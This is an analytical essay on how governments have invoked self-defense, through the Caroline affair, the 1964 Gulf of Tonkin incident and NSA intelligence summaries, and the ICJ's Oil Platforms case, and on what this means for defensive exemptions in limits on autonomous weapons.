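# Attacks labeled as self-defense, and what they mean for limits on autonomous weapons

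## What self-defense permits and why limits exempt it

Self-defense, in the law and practice of war, is the use of force to stop an attack. Nearly every rule that restricts armed force makes an exception for it, from the Charter of the United Nations to a navy's orders to its captains, and governments and commanders have repeatedly used that exception for other kinds of attack. Some falsely reported coming under fire. Others stretched the meaning of "attack" or "threat", or reclassified weapons on paper so that a treaty would not count them. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and limits on them could have the same weakness. If a government restricts how many attacks these weapons may make but exempts defensive ones, the restriction will work only as well as someone can tell defensive attacks from others.

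### The ban on force and its exception

Until the early twentieth century, claiming self-defense mattered little in law because states could lawfully go to war when they chose, as Nolte and Randelzhofer explain in *Article 51* (2012), a commentary on the Charter. Governments made the claim mainly for political effect. It began to matter legally when states renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 and kept only the right to defend themselves.

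The United Nations Charter of 1945 went further by requiring members, in Article 2(4), to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against the territory or political independence of any state, which rules out a single air raid as well as a declared war. Two exceptions are still in effect. One is force that the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security, uses or authorizes. The other is self-defense under Article 51, which preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defense means using force to defend another state or, in American military usage, a partner force.

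Article 51 permits self-defense against an "armed attack," which is narrower than a "use of force." In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. A state that suffers a smaller one, such as a brief exchange of fire at a border, may take the matter to the Security Council or use force on its own soil, but on this reading it may not strike across the border. Critics object that this gap between the two terms leaves the victim without effective protection. Nolte and Randelzhofer agree but still defend the gap, because small exchanges of fire can grow into wars.

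The right also lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report its actions to the Council "immediately". This duty had little practical effect during the Cold War, according to Nolte and Randelzhofer. States began to report more often after the court observed, in the same 1986 judgment, that failure to report may suggest a government did not believe its own claim.

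A state can easily send the Council a letter, however. Khachatryan recounts in *The Best Available Self-Defense* that both Washington and Tehran invoked Article 51 before the Council after American and Israeli strikes opened a war with Iran in February 2026. The Council may also be unable to act on such letters, because each of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement, not from votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member that claims self-defense can therefore veto those measures and block the body that ought to judge its claim.

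### The *Caroline* and the conditions of lawful defense

Article 51 doesn't say how much force a defender may use or how imminent an attack must be. For that, lawyers look to customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. They usually start with the Caroline case, which arose when British forces destroyed an American steamboat in 1837.

In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, Canadian territory in the Niagara River. A small American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried men and arms to them. On the night of December 29, a British-Canadian party crossed to the American shore, where the steamer was docked, set it on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defense, and the United States protested. The dispute became dangerous after New York arrested a British subject in 1840 and tried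 him for murder over the raid. A jury acquitted him.

Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set out in 1841 what Britain would have to prove, and repeated it in a letter of July 27, 1842 to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton. Green's *Docking the Caroline* reproduces the passage. Britain had to show that the need for self-defense was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders did "nothing unreasonable or excessive". It also had to show that warning the people on board would have been useless or impracticable, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the vessel would not have been enough.

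Ashburton replied the next day. He accepted Webster's statement of the law and maintained that the facts satisfied it. The two governments thus agreed on the rule almost word for word but disagreed about whether the raid met it.

Modern lawyers draw three conditions from this exchange, though the content of each has changed. *Necessity* means that the defender had no reasonable alternative to force. Green compared Webster's formula with the conduct of states since 1945 and concludes that "overwhelming" is now too strict a requirement. Most governments accepted Britain's recapture of the Falkland Islands in 1982 as self-defense, although the Argentine occupation hardly threatened Britain's survival. A state also does not have to try every form of negotiation first if it would be unreasonable to expect that.

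*Proportionality* limits the size of the response. Green finds that states mostly compare the response with what it takes to end the attack, and sometimes with the scale of the attack itself. Under the first test, a lawful response may be much larger than the attack that prompted it. In 2006 Israel and Russia both applied that test to Israel's campaign against Hezbollah in Lebanon, and they disagreed completely about the result. The response may not serve mainly to punish or deter, although Nolte and Randelzhofer see no harm in a government also having those motives, as long as the action visibly works to repel the attack. This allowance is generous because a government's chief motive is hard to establish from outside.

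*Imminence* distinguishes anticipatory self-defense, which is force used against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, from preventive force, which is used when no attack is imminent but a threat may develop later. Lawyers still dispute whether Article 51 permits even anticipatory self-defense. Opponents point out that outsiders can rarely measure imminence objectively, so in practice the state that wants to strike decides whether an attack is imminent.

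Webster's letter has become the standard authority for striking first, but its history fits that use badly. Green writes that the rebels had yet to attack Canadian territory. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, follows the archival work of the legal historian Craig Forcese and reports that the rebels had already occupied Navy Island and shelled the Canadian mainland and shipping on the river. Waxman admits that he made Green's mistake in earlier writing. Waxman's later account is more convincing, because an armed force on Canadian soil was already an attack in progress. If that account is right, the best-known precedent for anticipatory self-defense comes from a raid against an attack that had begun weeks earlier.

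### A state, a unit and a weapon

The *Caroline* conditions apply to disputes between states, but people also claim "defense" at smaller scales, down to the level of a single weapon. Suppose a shore battery fires a missile at a destroyer, and the ship's close-in gun detects the missile, tracks it and shoots it down. The Phalanx gun on American warships can do all of this automatically, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The gun destroys an object already on its way to the ship, and an investigator can later check the claim of defense against the radar and firing records.

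The captain may then fire on the battery in unit self-defense, which is a commander's authority to protect his or her own unit without further approval. The captain does not need to decide whether the ship's own state has suffered an armed attack in the sense of Article 51. Under American rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire, an attack on the ship or the imminent threat of one is enough. Finally, the government at home may decide to bomb missile bases throughout the country. The state is then going to war, which requires an armed attack, a necessary and proportionate response, and a report to the Council.

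Sources disagree about where the captain's authority comes from. *Unit Self-Defence* (2014), a guest post on the law blog Opinio Juris, treats it as part of the state's own right, which the national chain of command delegates in limited circumstances. An essay from the Royal Australian Navy concludes, contrary to Australian policy, that the right is inherent in the unit. The disagreement matters in practice because a government can attach conditions to authority it delegates, including a limit on its use, but an inherent right leaves much less to negotiate.

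A self-defense claim that is sound for a unit in contact with an enemy is easily used to justify a state's decision to bomb another country. The American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, used one this way in June 2025, after American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities. He justified the operation partly as "the collective self-defence of our troops and our ally Israel". Troops under rocket fire may shoot at the launchers, but nobody was firing on American troops from the nuclear sites. Groups that Iran backed had attacked American assets earlier, but an analysis in ANU Reporter, the magazine of the Australian National University, found none of those attacks directly related to the strikes.

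### Why limits exempt self-defense

A simpler ban on force, with no self-defense exception to misuse, was never an option. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, where states negotiated the UN Charter, middle-ranking powers refused to give up the right to defend themselves, according to *Self-Defence as a Justification for War*. Their refusal is understandable, because a state without that right would have to take the first attack, which can decide a war, and then wait for a Security Council that might act late or not at all.

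Commanders reason in the same way. Gaggioli (2018) notes in a survey of military practice that rules of engagement cannot restrict self-defense because armed forces regard the right as inherent. Some also make it a duty. Under the American standing rules, a commander must defend the unit, and according to Opinio Juris, superiors can hold accountable any commander who fails to do so. No state or commander will accept a rule that requires waiting to be hit, so states would either refuse to sign a limit that ignores this or their forces would abandon it in the first engagement.

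Limits on autonomous weapons face the same demand for an exemption. An *engagement cap* limits how many attacks autonomous weapons may make in a given time without fresh human approval, such as ten in an hour. It is meant to keep a fight from moving faster than the people responsible for it can direct it. But if twenty missiles came at a ship within a minute and its guns stopped after the tenth, the ship would be lost. Any navy would therefore insist on a *defensive exemption*, a clause that frees defensive action from the limit. Interceptions would then not count toward the ten.

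Exempting self-defense makes the cap acceptable but also gives people a reason to misuse the exemption. Nolte and Randelzhofer report that as states tightened the ban on force, they invoked self-defense more often, eventually for almost every military action they took on their own. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1986 that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule, even if the appeal is unfounded. That is a fair point about whether a rule survives as law, but it is less reassuring for an engagement cap, which is meant to hold down the number of attacks.

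### Four ways an attack comes to carry the label

The most straightforward way to mislabel an attack as self-defense is a *pretextual claim*, in which officials assert an attack or an imminent threat while knowing or suspecting that the basis for it is false. An honest mistake is different, but it can become a pretextual claim. In 1964, for example, American officials kept relying on a report of a naval attack in the Gulf of Tonkin after doubts about it had reached them. Outsiders struggle to expose such claims because the side making them usually holds the logs, intercepts and radar tracks.

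An *expansive claim* relies on a broad reading of the rule and can be made without false facts. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), an essay by the retired military lawyer Thomas Oakley, is a careful example. Oakley argues that lawyers overemphasize imminence and that the *Caroline* test is about necessity, which requires an armed attack or something equivalent, committed or threatened; no workable alternative to force; and competent intelligence that force is required now. A state could meet the last condition without evidence of a coming strike if its adversary would soon be too strong to attack. Oakley does ask governments to publish the facts behind each condition, which is more than many have done. But a state that has months before its adversary becomes too strong has ample time to deliberate, and Webster's formula allowed force only when there was no time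 to do so. Under Oakley's reading, much of what other lawyers call preventive force counts as self-defense.

In cases of provocation, by contrast, the attack that a government answers is real. A commander might send patrols ever closer to an enemy position until somebody shoots, or a government might strike first and then present the reply as the start of the fighting. In the second case, the government cannot claim self-defense, because, as Khachatryan writes, "there is no right to defend against an act of self-defense". An aggressor who fights off the victim's response only continues the original wrong. Applying that principle requires knowing who started the fighting, and the earlier moves are often secret or ambiguous. Investigators who start with the first shot in the official account will miss them.

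The last way is reclassification, in which someone changes the category of a force, weapon or operation without changing the thing itself. This requires no enemy attack or even a threat. In 1990–91, the Soviet Union reassigned army tanks to coastal defense, a category it claimed was outside a new treaty's limits. An officer can also reclassify a planned strike afterward by logging it as a response to a threat. An engagement cap would be especially vulnerable to this because its count depends on how people or software classify each attack. An attack logged as defensive would not count toward the cap, whatever it hit.

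## The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

On the night of August 4, 1964, two American destroyers off North Vietnam reported that torpedo boats were attacking them, but no boats were there. The next day American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval bases in the name of self-defense, and on August 7 Congress authorized President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia. Johnson's ability to widen the war was limited by the UN Charter, which bans the use of force, and by the American Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. The reported attack gave him a claim to self-defense under Article 51 of the Charter and made it very hard for members of Congress to vote no.

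Most of the proof that no attack took place was in the files of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the American government. *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* (2001), by NSA historian Robert Hanyok, draws on 122 relevant intelligence reports from those files, while the agency's official version used 15. The NSA kept Hanyok's paper secret until 2005.

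### Raids from the south and a patrol offshore

At the start of 1964 the Pentagon took charge of OPLAN 34A, a covert program of raids on North Vietnam. Americans planned the raids, trained the crews and supplied the boats, but the commandos who carried them out were mostly South Vietnamese. The raids were meant to persuade the government in Hanoi to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The raiders suffered heavy losses on land, and in July General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, switched to shelling the coast from patrol boats (U.S. Naval Institute, *Truth About Tonkin*, 2008).

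The Navy ran a separate program, the Desoto patrols, in which destroyers sailed along the coast carrying a van of radio interceptors on deck. The destroyer *Maddox* had orders to locate coastal radars and could go within eight nautical miles of the mainland and within four nautical miles of the islands. Staff at American listening stations in the region knew that the patrols were also meant to provoke North Vietnamese reactions and record them. Hanyok found no joint planning between the patrols and the raids. But the Navy ordered a patrol partly because Westmoreland had asked for intelligence on the places the raiders were about to attack. Officers on the North Vietnamese coast had good reason to think the patrols and raids were connected.

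On the night of July 30–31, raiders shelled the islands of Hon Me and Hon Ngu. By August 1 the *Maddox* was sailing nine miles from Hon Me.

### August 2: a real attack

North Vietnamese stations tracked the *Maddox* and gathered torpedo boats at Hon Me. On the morning of August 2, the NSA warned American commands in the Pacific that the raids had put Hanoi on guard and that it might react to the patrol more severely than expected. The NSA did not address the warning to the *Maddox*, but the interceptors on board picked up signs of an attack themselves. The North Vietnamese command was in some confusion. Its headquarters in Haiphong recalled the boats, telling them not to fight by day, but an attack order with a later time on it apparently overrode the recall.

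Three boats approached the *Maddox* that afternoon. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the ship, reported that he would fire in self-defense if necessary and told the gunners to shoot if the boats came within 10,000 yards. At about 3:05 p.m. the ship fired three warning rounds. The boats kept coming and launched torpedoes, which missed. Gunfire from the *Maddox* and four jets from the carrier *Ticonderoga* damaged all three boats, and at least four North Vietnamese sailors died. One machine-gun bullet hit the destroyer.

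The *Maddox* fired first, with warning shots. An American report from that day, reproduced in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Formerly Classified Documents from 2 Aug 4 Aug 1964*, describes the captain as returning fire, and according to Hanyok the Johnson administration never disclosed the warning shots. It had little reason to hide them, because torpedo boats closing at high speed after an intercepted order to attack are about as clear a case for unit self-defense as a captain will meet. The raids on the islands were a bigger problem for the American account, because they gave North Vietnam a self-defense argument of its own.

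Johnson did not retaliate. He sent a protest note, added a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, and ordered the patrol to destroy any force that attacked again, according to a chronology the NSA later released. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought a local commander might have acted on impulse.

### August 4: the attack that did not happen

The raiders returned on the night of August 3–4 and shelled a radar station and a security post on the mainland. Hanoi protested and accused the two destroyers of taking part.

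The next alarm came from a misread message. Early in the evening of August 4, a Marine listening unit at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, sent a top-priority warning of a possible naval operation against the patrol that night. The intercepted message ordered certain boats to get ready for "military operations", with no target given. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or a voyage. A Navy station at San Miguel in the Philippines translated the same message as an instruction about refueling. That fits the boats' situation, since two of those hit on August 2 were waiting for a tow. But San Miguel gave its version a lower priority and released it about two hours after the shooting was over. Phu Bai's own report that the boats were under tow went out at almost the minute the destroyers opened fire.

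Herrick had only the first warning. The night was stormy, with waves up to six feet, and one important radar on each ship was out of order. Contacts appeared on the screens from several directions, stayed for a few radar sweeps and vanished. At 9:34 p.m. one appeared 9,800 yards from the *Maddox*, approached at nearly forty knots and turned away at 6,200 yards. Officers aboard thought the turn marked the end of a torpedo run, although North Vietnamese crews were supposed to launch from within 1,000 yards.

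Both ships then swerved to avoid torpedoes. Each time the *Maddox* turned sharply, its rudder reflected the noise of its own propellers, and the sonar operators mistook it for another torpedo. By the end, the Americans had counted more than twenty. The *Turner Joy*, whose sonar detected none all night, fired over 300 rounds. Commander James Stockdale, a pilot from the *Ticonderoga*, flew low over the ships for more than ninety minutes and, as the Naval Institute quotes him, saw "nothing there but black water and American firepower".

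Herrick questioned the crew and had doubts within hours. In a message that reached Washington at about 1:30 p.m. on August 4 (the capital was twelve hours behind), he wrote that many of the contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful". He blamed freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" and asked for a complete evaluation before anyone took further action. But a little over an hour later he wrote that he was "certain that original ambush was bonafide". Officials could therefore find support in his messages for either going ahead or waiting.

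### The intercept that settled the matter

Johnson had approved a retaliatory strike by about 2 p.m., but the decision wasn't final because McNamara wanted confirmation. At about 4 p.m., McNamara asked Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, whether there might have been no attack. Sharp said there was a "slight possibility" of that, and they agreed to hold the strike until Sharp had a definite report.

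An NSA translation of another intercept persuaded them. It read like a North Vietnamese report after a battle, in which the writer claimed to have shot down two enemy planes and admitted that "we had sacrificed two ships". Sharp told the Joint Staff in Washington that this "pins it down better than anything so far". McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, listed five proofs of the attack. Two came from this one translation, and a third was Sharp's own judgment, which plainly relied on the translation. The other two were reports of a searchlight and of lights on a boat.

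Hanyok found that the translation was badly wrong. San Miguel had translated the key phrase as "two comrades", and the Vietnamese words for "comrade" and "boat" are nothing alike. The NSA had also combined two separate messages. The first probably concerned the casualties of August 2. The second described aircraft falling into the sea, most likely flares or illuminating shells that observers had seen from a distance. The timing was also suspicious, because a North Vietnamese operator had logged the message about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, while the supposed battle was still going on, and someone had needed time before that to write, encrypt and deliver it. The NSA's analysts were unsure which day's fighting it described and chose August 4 because the times coincided, a decision Hanyok calls a mental "coin toss".

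The lack of intercepts is even better evidence. On August 2 American stations had heard the North Vietnamese tracking the ship, passing orders and talking from boat to boat. On the night of August 4 they heard no such communications about an attack and detected no radar signals from attacking boats. The NSA later suggested that the attackers had come from a base at Quang Khe. To reach the point where the *Maddox* first detected them, they would have had to travel at nearly seventy miles an hour, 58 percent above the top speed of the boats stationed there.

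### The strikes, the Security Council and Congress

The first American aircraft took off about eleven hours after the destroyers stopped firing. They hit most of North Vietnam's naval installations and an oil depot at Vinh. North Vietnamese gunners shot down two planes. One pilot died and the other was captured.

Johnson told television viewers that violence against American forces "must be met not only with alert defense, but with positive reply". This distinction was unhelpful to a government relying on Article 51, because force used in reply to an attack that is already over looks like a reprisal, and most lawyers hold that the Charter forbids armed reprisals. The government could respond that two attacks in three days made a third likely. *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident*, a chapter on the legality of the strikes, treats two questions as still controversial: their timing, and whether a state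 can validly defend itself on the basis of a factual mistake.

At the Security Council on August 5, the Soviet delegate asked for a day's delay to get instructions. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, objected, citing the duty to report measures of self-defense immediately. The United States did report promptly, but its report was false. North Vietnam's reply, circulated as a United Nations document at the Soviet mission's request (1964), called the second attack a fabrication. The attack had not happened, but the United States probably had not made it up deliberately. The other members had two contradictory accounts from interested governments and no access to the intercepts that could have shown which was correct.

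William Bundy of the State Department had drafted a congressional resolution in June, before the incident, but Johnson had shelved it for fear of looking warlike before the November election. The final text, as given in Alpha History's *The US Congress' Gulf of Tonkin Resolution (1964)*, stated as fact that North Vietnam had "deliberately and repeatedly attacked" American ships. It authorized the president to repel armed attacks on American forces and "to prevent further aggression", which did not require an attack. Johnson remarked that the resolution "was like Grandma's nightshirt. It covers everything." On August 7 the House passed it by 416 votes to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 2, with Wayne Morse and Ernest Gruening against.

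President Johnson signed the resolution on August 10. At the height of the war that followed, more than half a million Americans were serving in Indochina. The resolution's repeal became law in January 1971. Congress tried to regain some control over decisions to go to war with the War Powers Resolution of 1973. Hanyok observes that the administration could have based its request on the real attack of August 2. Later doubts would then have focused on the resolution itself and much less on the honesty of the officials who requested it.

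### What the NSA left out

In one of several summaries issued in the days after the incident, dated August 6, the NSA claimed that the intercepts "demonstrate irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had fought the destroyers. It quoted a message that "Khoai had met the enemy"; Khoai was probably the torpedo squadron's commander. The original message was an instruction for what one boat should do *when* it met the enemy. In an earlier summary, the NSA reported that two bombers, which it presumed were North Vietnamese, had shadowed the patrol. In the original message, a North Vietnamese merchant ship had reported two propeller planes, which were probably American.

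McNamara, too, found the August 6 summary insufficient, according to a Defense Intelligence Agency representative who called the NSA that afternoon. The NSA then urgently asked the intercept team on the *Maddox* for anything that would prove an attack. The team replied within five hours that it had nothing. Congress voted on August 7.

The NSA's fullest account was a chronology dated October 14, 1964. Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports from August 3 to 6 that were relevant to the supposed attack. The chronology used six of them, all of which could be read as signs of hostile intent. It left out the other 53, about 90 percent, including the reports on the towing of the damaged boats, evidence that the North Vietnamese did not know where the destroyers were, and North Vietnamese orders to their vessels to stay away from the Americans.

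Hanyok concluded that people at the NSA had deliberately made the intelligence fit the Navy's claim. He attributes this to the mid-level staff who handled the reports, and thinks they believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it. Senior leaders seem to have stayed out of the work, and the participants denied that the administration had pressured them. Hanyok found no manufactured evidence. His study describes genuine fragments taken out of context, although the Naval Institute reports that he found falsified signals.

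### The dispute over intent

Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, disputed this in *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). Giles agreed that no attack had occurred but denied that the agency had skewed or withheld anything. In his account, the NSA sent its intercept reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and other recipients as it produced them, so officials could have read the contrary evidence. The October chronology was an internal history that very few people received. Johnson himself heard about the uncertainty over whether an intercept meant "comrades" or "boats". The NSA's analysts, working from ambiguous intercepts, were in no position to contradict sailors who said they had been attacked.

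*A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (Hanyok, 2006) answered each of these points. A memorandum of August 31, 1964, to the heads of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency shows that the chronology began as a joint review of the incident by the two agencies. The experts who briefed Johnson wrongly told him that the word "comrades" could mean either men or boats. They could have settled the question by looking at the Vietnamese text.

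That text is now missing, and so is San Miguel's full translation. Giles suggested that the NSA had destroyed them routinely, as it did raw intercepts. Hanyok replied that these were finished reports and their attachments, and that the agency had kept documents of that kind for other messages from the same days.

The two also disagreed about how much the intercepts mattered. Giles cited McNamara's 1968 testimony, given in answer to a friendly question, that he would have reached the same conclusion without them. But on the afternoon of August 4, McNamara and Sharp held the strike until the translation had convinced them, which is better evidence than the testimony.

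Giles is right that a chronology written in October could not have misled anyone in August. Hanyok's own reply also weakens his claim that the NSA kept officials from the full story, since it shows that San Miguel's "comrades" version reached Sharp and added to the doubts. But distributing scattered reports widely does not excuse misquoting them in summaries, and Giles himself found it "curious" that the chronology did not address the analysts' doubts. Hanyok has the better case on the selection of evidence, but his case on motive is weaker, as he partly concedes. No document records a plan, and in 2006 he called the effort "most likely deliberate".

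### Forty-one years of correction

On September 18, 1964, the crews of two other destroyers on a Desoto patrol in the gulf fired nearly 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. This time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search of the area while planning for another strike continued. The searchers found no wreckage or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. Herrick had proposed the same kind of search in August. If Johnson had waited a day for its results, he would probably have had no reason to retaliate then either.

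The public correction took much longer. The journalist I. F. Stone questioned the second attack within weeks, but the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first official inquiry to test it on February 20, 1968, in a hearing published as *The Gulf of Tonkin, The 1964 Incidents*. McNamara told the committee that the intercepts were "unimpeachable". The senators could check this only against the material in the NSA's chronology, but many remained skeptical.

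In January 1972 Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director, privately conceded to the committee's chief of staff that the decisive intercept might refer to August 2, but the agency did not change its official position. When another Senate committee asked about the incident in 1975, the NSA deliberately gave it only what the first had received. As late as 1986, an NSA school history described the intercept evidence as persuasive. In 1996 the historian Edwin Moïse published a detailed case that the attack had not happened, using Vietnamese sources and heavily censored NSA reports.

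Hanyok's study appeared in a classified NSA journal in 2001. The researcher Matthew Aid requested it in April 2004 and went to the *New York Times* after learning that senior officials were trying to block the study's release. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), the newspaper reported that the officials feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence behind the Iraq war. The NSA released the study with more than 140 other documents on December 1, 2005, and a second batch, including Giles's rebuttal, in May 2006. The resolution that the claim helped to pass had ended more than thirty years earlier, but the agency did not formally retract the claim. On its *Gulf of Tonkin* page, the NSA wrote that it did not intend to prove or disprove any set of conclusions.

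### What Johnson and McNamara knew

The original alarm was almost certainly sincere. Phu Bai sent its mistaken warning before anyone had fired a shot, and the crews spent hours shooting at contacts and dodging supposed torpedoes. Different crews made the same mistake six weeks later. McNamara's question to Sharp and his dissatisfaction with the August 6 summary also suggest that he was still trying to find out what had happened.

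It is less clear when Johnson and McNamara stopped believing in the attack, or whether McNamara ever did. Ray Cline, a deputy director of the CIA, later said that intelligence officials knew the Navy's reports were bad but had instructions to pass on facts without comment, because Johnson disliked uncertainty. The head of the NSA group responsible for the region seems to have been skeptical from the morning of August 5. Neither man's doubts are known to have reached the president before Congress voted. A few days after the incident, Johnson joked that the sailors "were just shooting at flying fish". The remark shows that he had doubts by then, but not whether he had them when he ordered the strikes.

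The evidence against McNamara is much stronger on the raids. In a public statement on August 4, held by the Naval History and Heritage Command, he spoke of "unprovoked attacks". Yet after the first attack he had said of the raids, on a recorded call with Johnson, that there was "no question but what that had bearing on it". The Joint Chiefs had since told the patrol to avoid the coast while raids were under way, according to The VVA Veteran, a magazine for Vietnam veterans. At a National Security Council meeting on August 4, CIA director John McCone said that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively to our attacks on their offshore islands". Two days later Senator Morse asked McNamara whether the raids had provoked North Vietnam. McNamara answered that the Navy had played no part in any such actions and was not aware of them, "if there were any".

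On the night of August 4, the claim of self-defense rested on an honest false alarm, although McNamara's description of the attacks as unprovoked was already misleading. The evidence that the NSA later protected the claim is the altered quotations in its summaries, the 53 omitted reports and the reuse of the same chronology for two Senate inquiries. Some of the people involved may have still believed in the attack, but they gave senators a selection of evidence that made the claim look much stronger than it was. They continued to do so after a deputy director of the agency had admitted that its main proof might be from a different day.

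## American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, 1987–88, and how a court tested the claim

In 1964 the Security Council had no way to check whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked the American destroyers. In 1987 and 1988 the United States again reported attacks on its ships, this time by Iran in the Persian Gulf, and destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. The International Court of Justice examined the American claim of self-defense in *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003) and found that the United States had not proved it. This is one of very few cases in which a court has required a government to prove that it acted in self-defense.

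### A missile, a mine and two rounds of attacks

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980. In 1984 Iraq began attacking tankers that carried Iranian oil, and over the next four years missiles, mines and gunboats hit merchant ships from many neutral countries. Kuwait believed that Iran was targeting its ships and asked outside powers for protection. The United States put eleven Kuwaiti ships under the American flag and began escorting them with warships in July 1987.

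One of these ships, the tanker *Sea Isle City*, had just finished an escorted voyage on October 16, 1987, when a missile hit it near a Kuwaiti oil terminal and injured six of the crew. The United States blamed Iran. Three days later, four American destroyers approached a platform in Iran's Reshadat oil complex and radioed a warning so the people on it could leave. They shelled the platform and blew up most of what remained, then attacked a second platform, R-4, which was not in the original plan. According to press reports, a Pentagon spokesman called the second platform a "target of opportunity". The complex was producing no oil at the time because earlier Iraqi attacks had damaged it.

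On April 14, 1988, the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in international waters while returning from escorting a convoy. The explosion injured ten sailors and badly damaged the ship, but nobody died. In the following days, Belgian, Dutch and American mine-clearing forces found several mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers. On April 18, American forces attacked two more oil complexes, Salman and Nasr. Iran said production at each stopped for about four years. The attacks were part of Operation Praying Mantis, in which the Americans also sank or crippled two Iranian frigates and destroyed other vessels and aircraft.

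### What Washington told the Security Council

The United States reported both rounds of attacks to the Council under Article 51 on the days they took place. In the first letter, it described the *Sea Isle City* strike as the latest in a series of Iranian attacks, which included laying mines and firing on American aircraft. It called Reshadat a military platform and accused the forces there of tracking American convoys by radar, coordinating minelaying, helping small boats attack neutral ships and shooting at helicopters.

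In the second letter, the U.S. government claimed to have "conclusive evidence" that the mines found near the *Roberts* had recently been made in Iran. It wrote that Iran had laid them in shipping lanes it knew American vessels used, and that the United States had warned Tehran about minelaying four times. It described its response as necessary and "proportionate to the threat". Fifteen years later, the judges compared these specific factual claims with the evidence.

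### How a trade treaty brought the claim to court

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. The United States had withdrawn its general consent in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it over another use of force. Iran relied instead on a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce, which allowed either country to bring disputes about the treaty to the court. In 1992 Iran sued, arguing that the attacks had violated the treaty's guarantee of freedom of commerce between the two countries' territories.

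The treaty exempted measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". The United States relied on this clause, with self-defense as a fallback, and asked for "a measure of discretion" in judging what was necessary. The court refused. It reasoned that the two countries could not have meant the exemption to cover unlawful force, so the attacks had to meet the conditions of self-defense. It also held that necessity in self-defense is "strict and objective", so the United States could not decide for itself whether its attacks qualified.

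### Whether Iran was responsible

The court placed the burden of proof on the United States, so the American claim failed if the evidence was too weak to show that Iran had fired the missile at the *Sea Isle City*. The judges did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired it.

American lawyers argued that the missile was a Chinese-made Silkworm, launched from the Fao peninsula, Iraqi territory that Iran had captured in 1986. Iran replied that the launch sites there had not worked since their capture and that Iraq, which wanted to draw other countries into the war, could have fired the missile. The Americans had no fragments of the missile. They offered satellite pictures, which the court found too unclear to show launch equipment, and a statement from a Kuwaiti officer who had seen a missile pass overhead. The officer gave it ten years later, and the signed Arabic version lacked a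 crucial detail, the missile's bearing. Shipping and defense publications had blamed Iran at the time, but the court could not tell what their reports were based on. Iran's president had threatened three months earlier to attack the Americans if they did not leave the region, but this did not prove who had fired the missile.

The evidence about the mine was much stronger. The serial numbers on mines near the *Roberts* matched those on other Iranian mines, including some that American forces had found in 1987 aboard an Iranian vessel, the *Iran Ajr*. Iran admitted that the vessel was carrying mines but denied that it was laying them. Because both Iran and Iraq were mining the Gulf, the court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

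### Whether the incidents were an armed attack

For the first round of American attacks, the court then assumed that Iran had done everything the United States alleged, and asked whether the incidents were grave enough to count as an armed attack. It took the threshold from its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Nicaragua had sued over American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting its government, and over the mining of its harbors. The United States claimed it was acting in collective self-defense of El Salvador, where it accused Nicaragua of arming rebels. The court held that a government can commit an armed attack by sending armed bands across a border, if they operate on a large enough scale, but not by only giving rebels weapons or supplies. El Salvador had not declared itself the victim of an armed attack until 1984, years after the American operations began,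 and its army had beaten back the rebels' main offensive months before those operations. The United States boycotted the hearings on the merits, lost, and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

The incidents up to October 1987 did not meet that threshold, even when the court added them together. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* in particular. Another damaged ship had an American owner but did not fly the American flag. The court found no persuasive evidence that Iranians had fired on helicopters, and nothing to show that Iran had laid its mines specifically to hit American vessels. The United States had not claimed to be defending the other neutral countries whose ships were hit, a claim that would have required a request from those countries.

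The requirement of a specific target is the weakest part of this reasoning, because a mine in a shipping lane hits whatever ship reaches it first, and a state that lays one has accepted that result. The court was more cautious about the *Roberts*, allowing that the mining of a single warship might be enough to justify self-defense. But it held that this attack had not been shown to justify the American response, partly because nobody had proved who laid the mine.

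### Targets and scale

Even if Iran had committed an armed attack, the United States had to show that destroying oil platforms was a necessary response. Iran admitted having some soldiers and equipment at Reshadat but described them as protection against Iraqi raids. American forces had taken documents from Reshadat and read them as proof of a military role, but Iran disputed the translations. The United States offered no such evidence for Salman and Nasr because its forces had not been able to board the platforms with the control centers.

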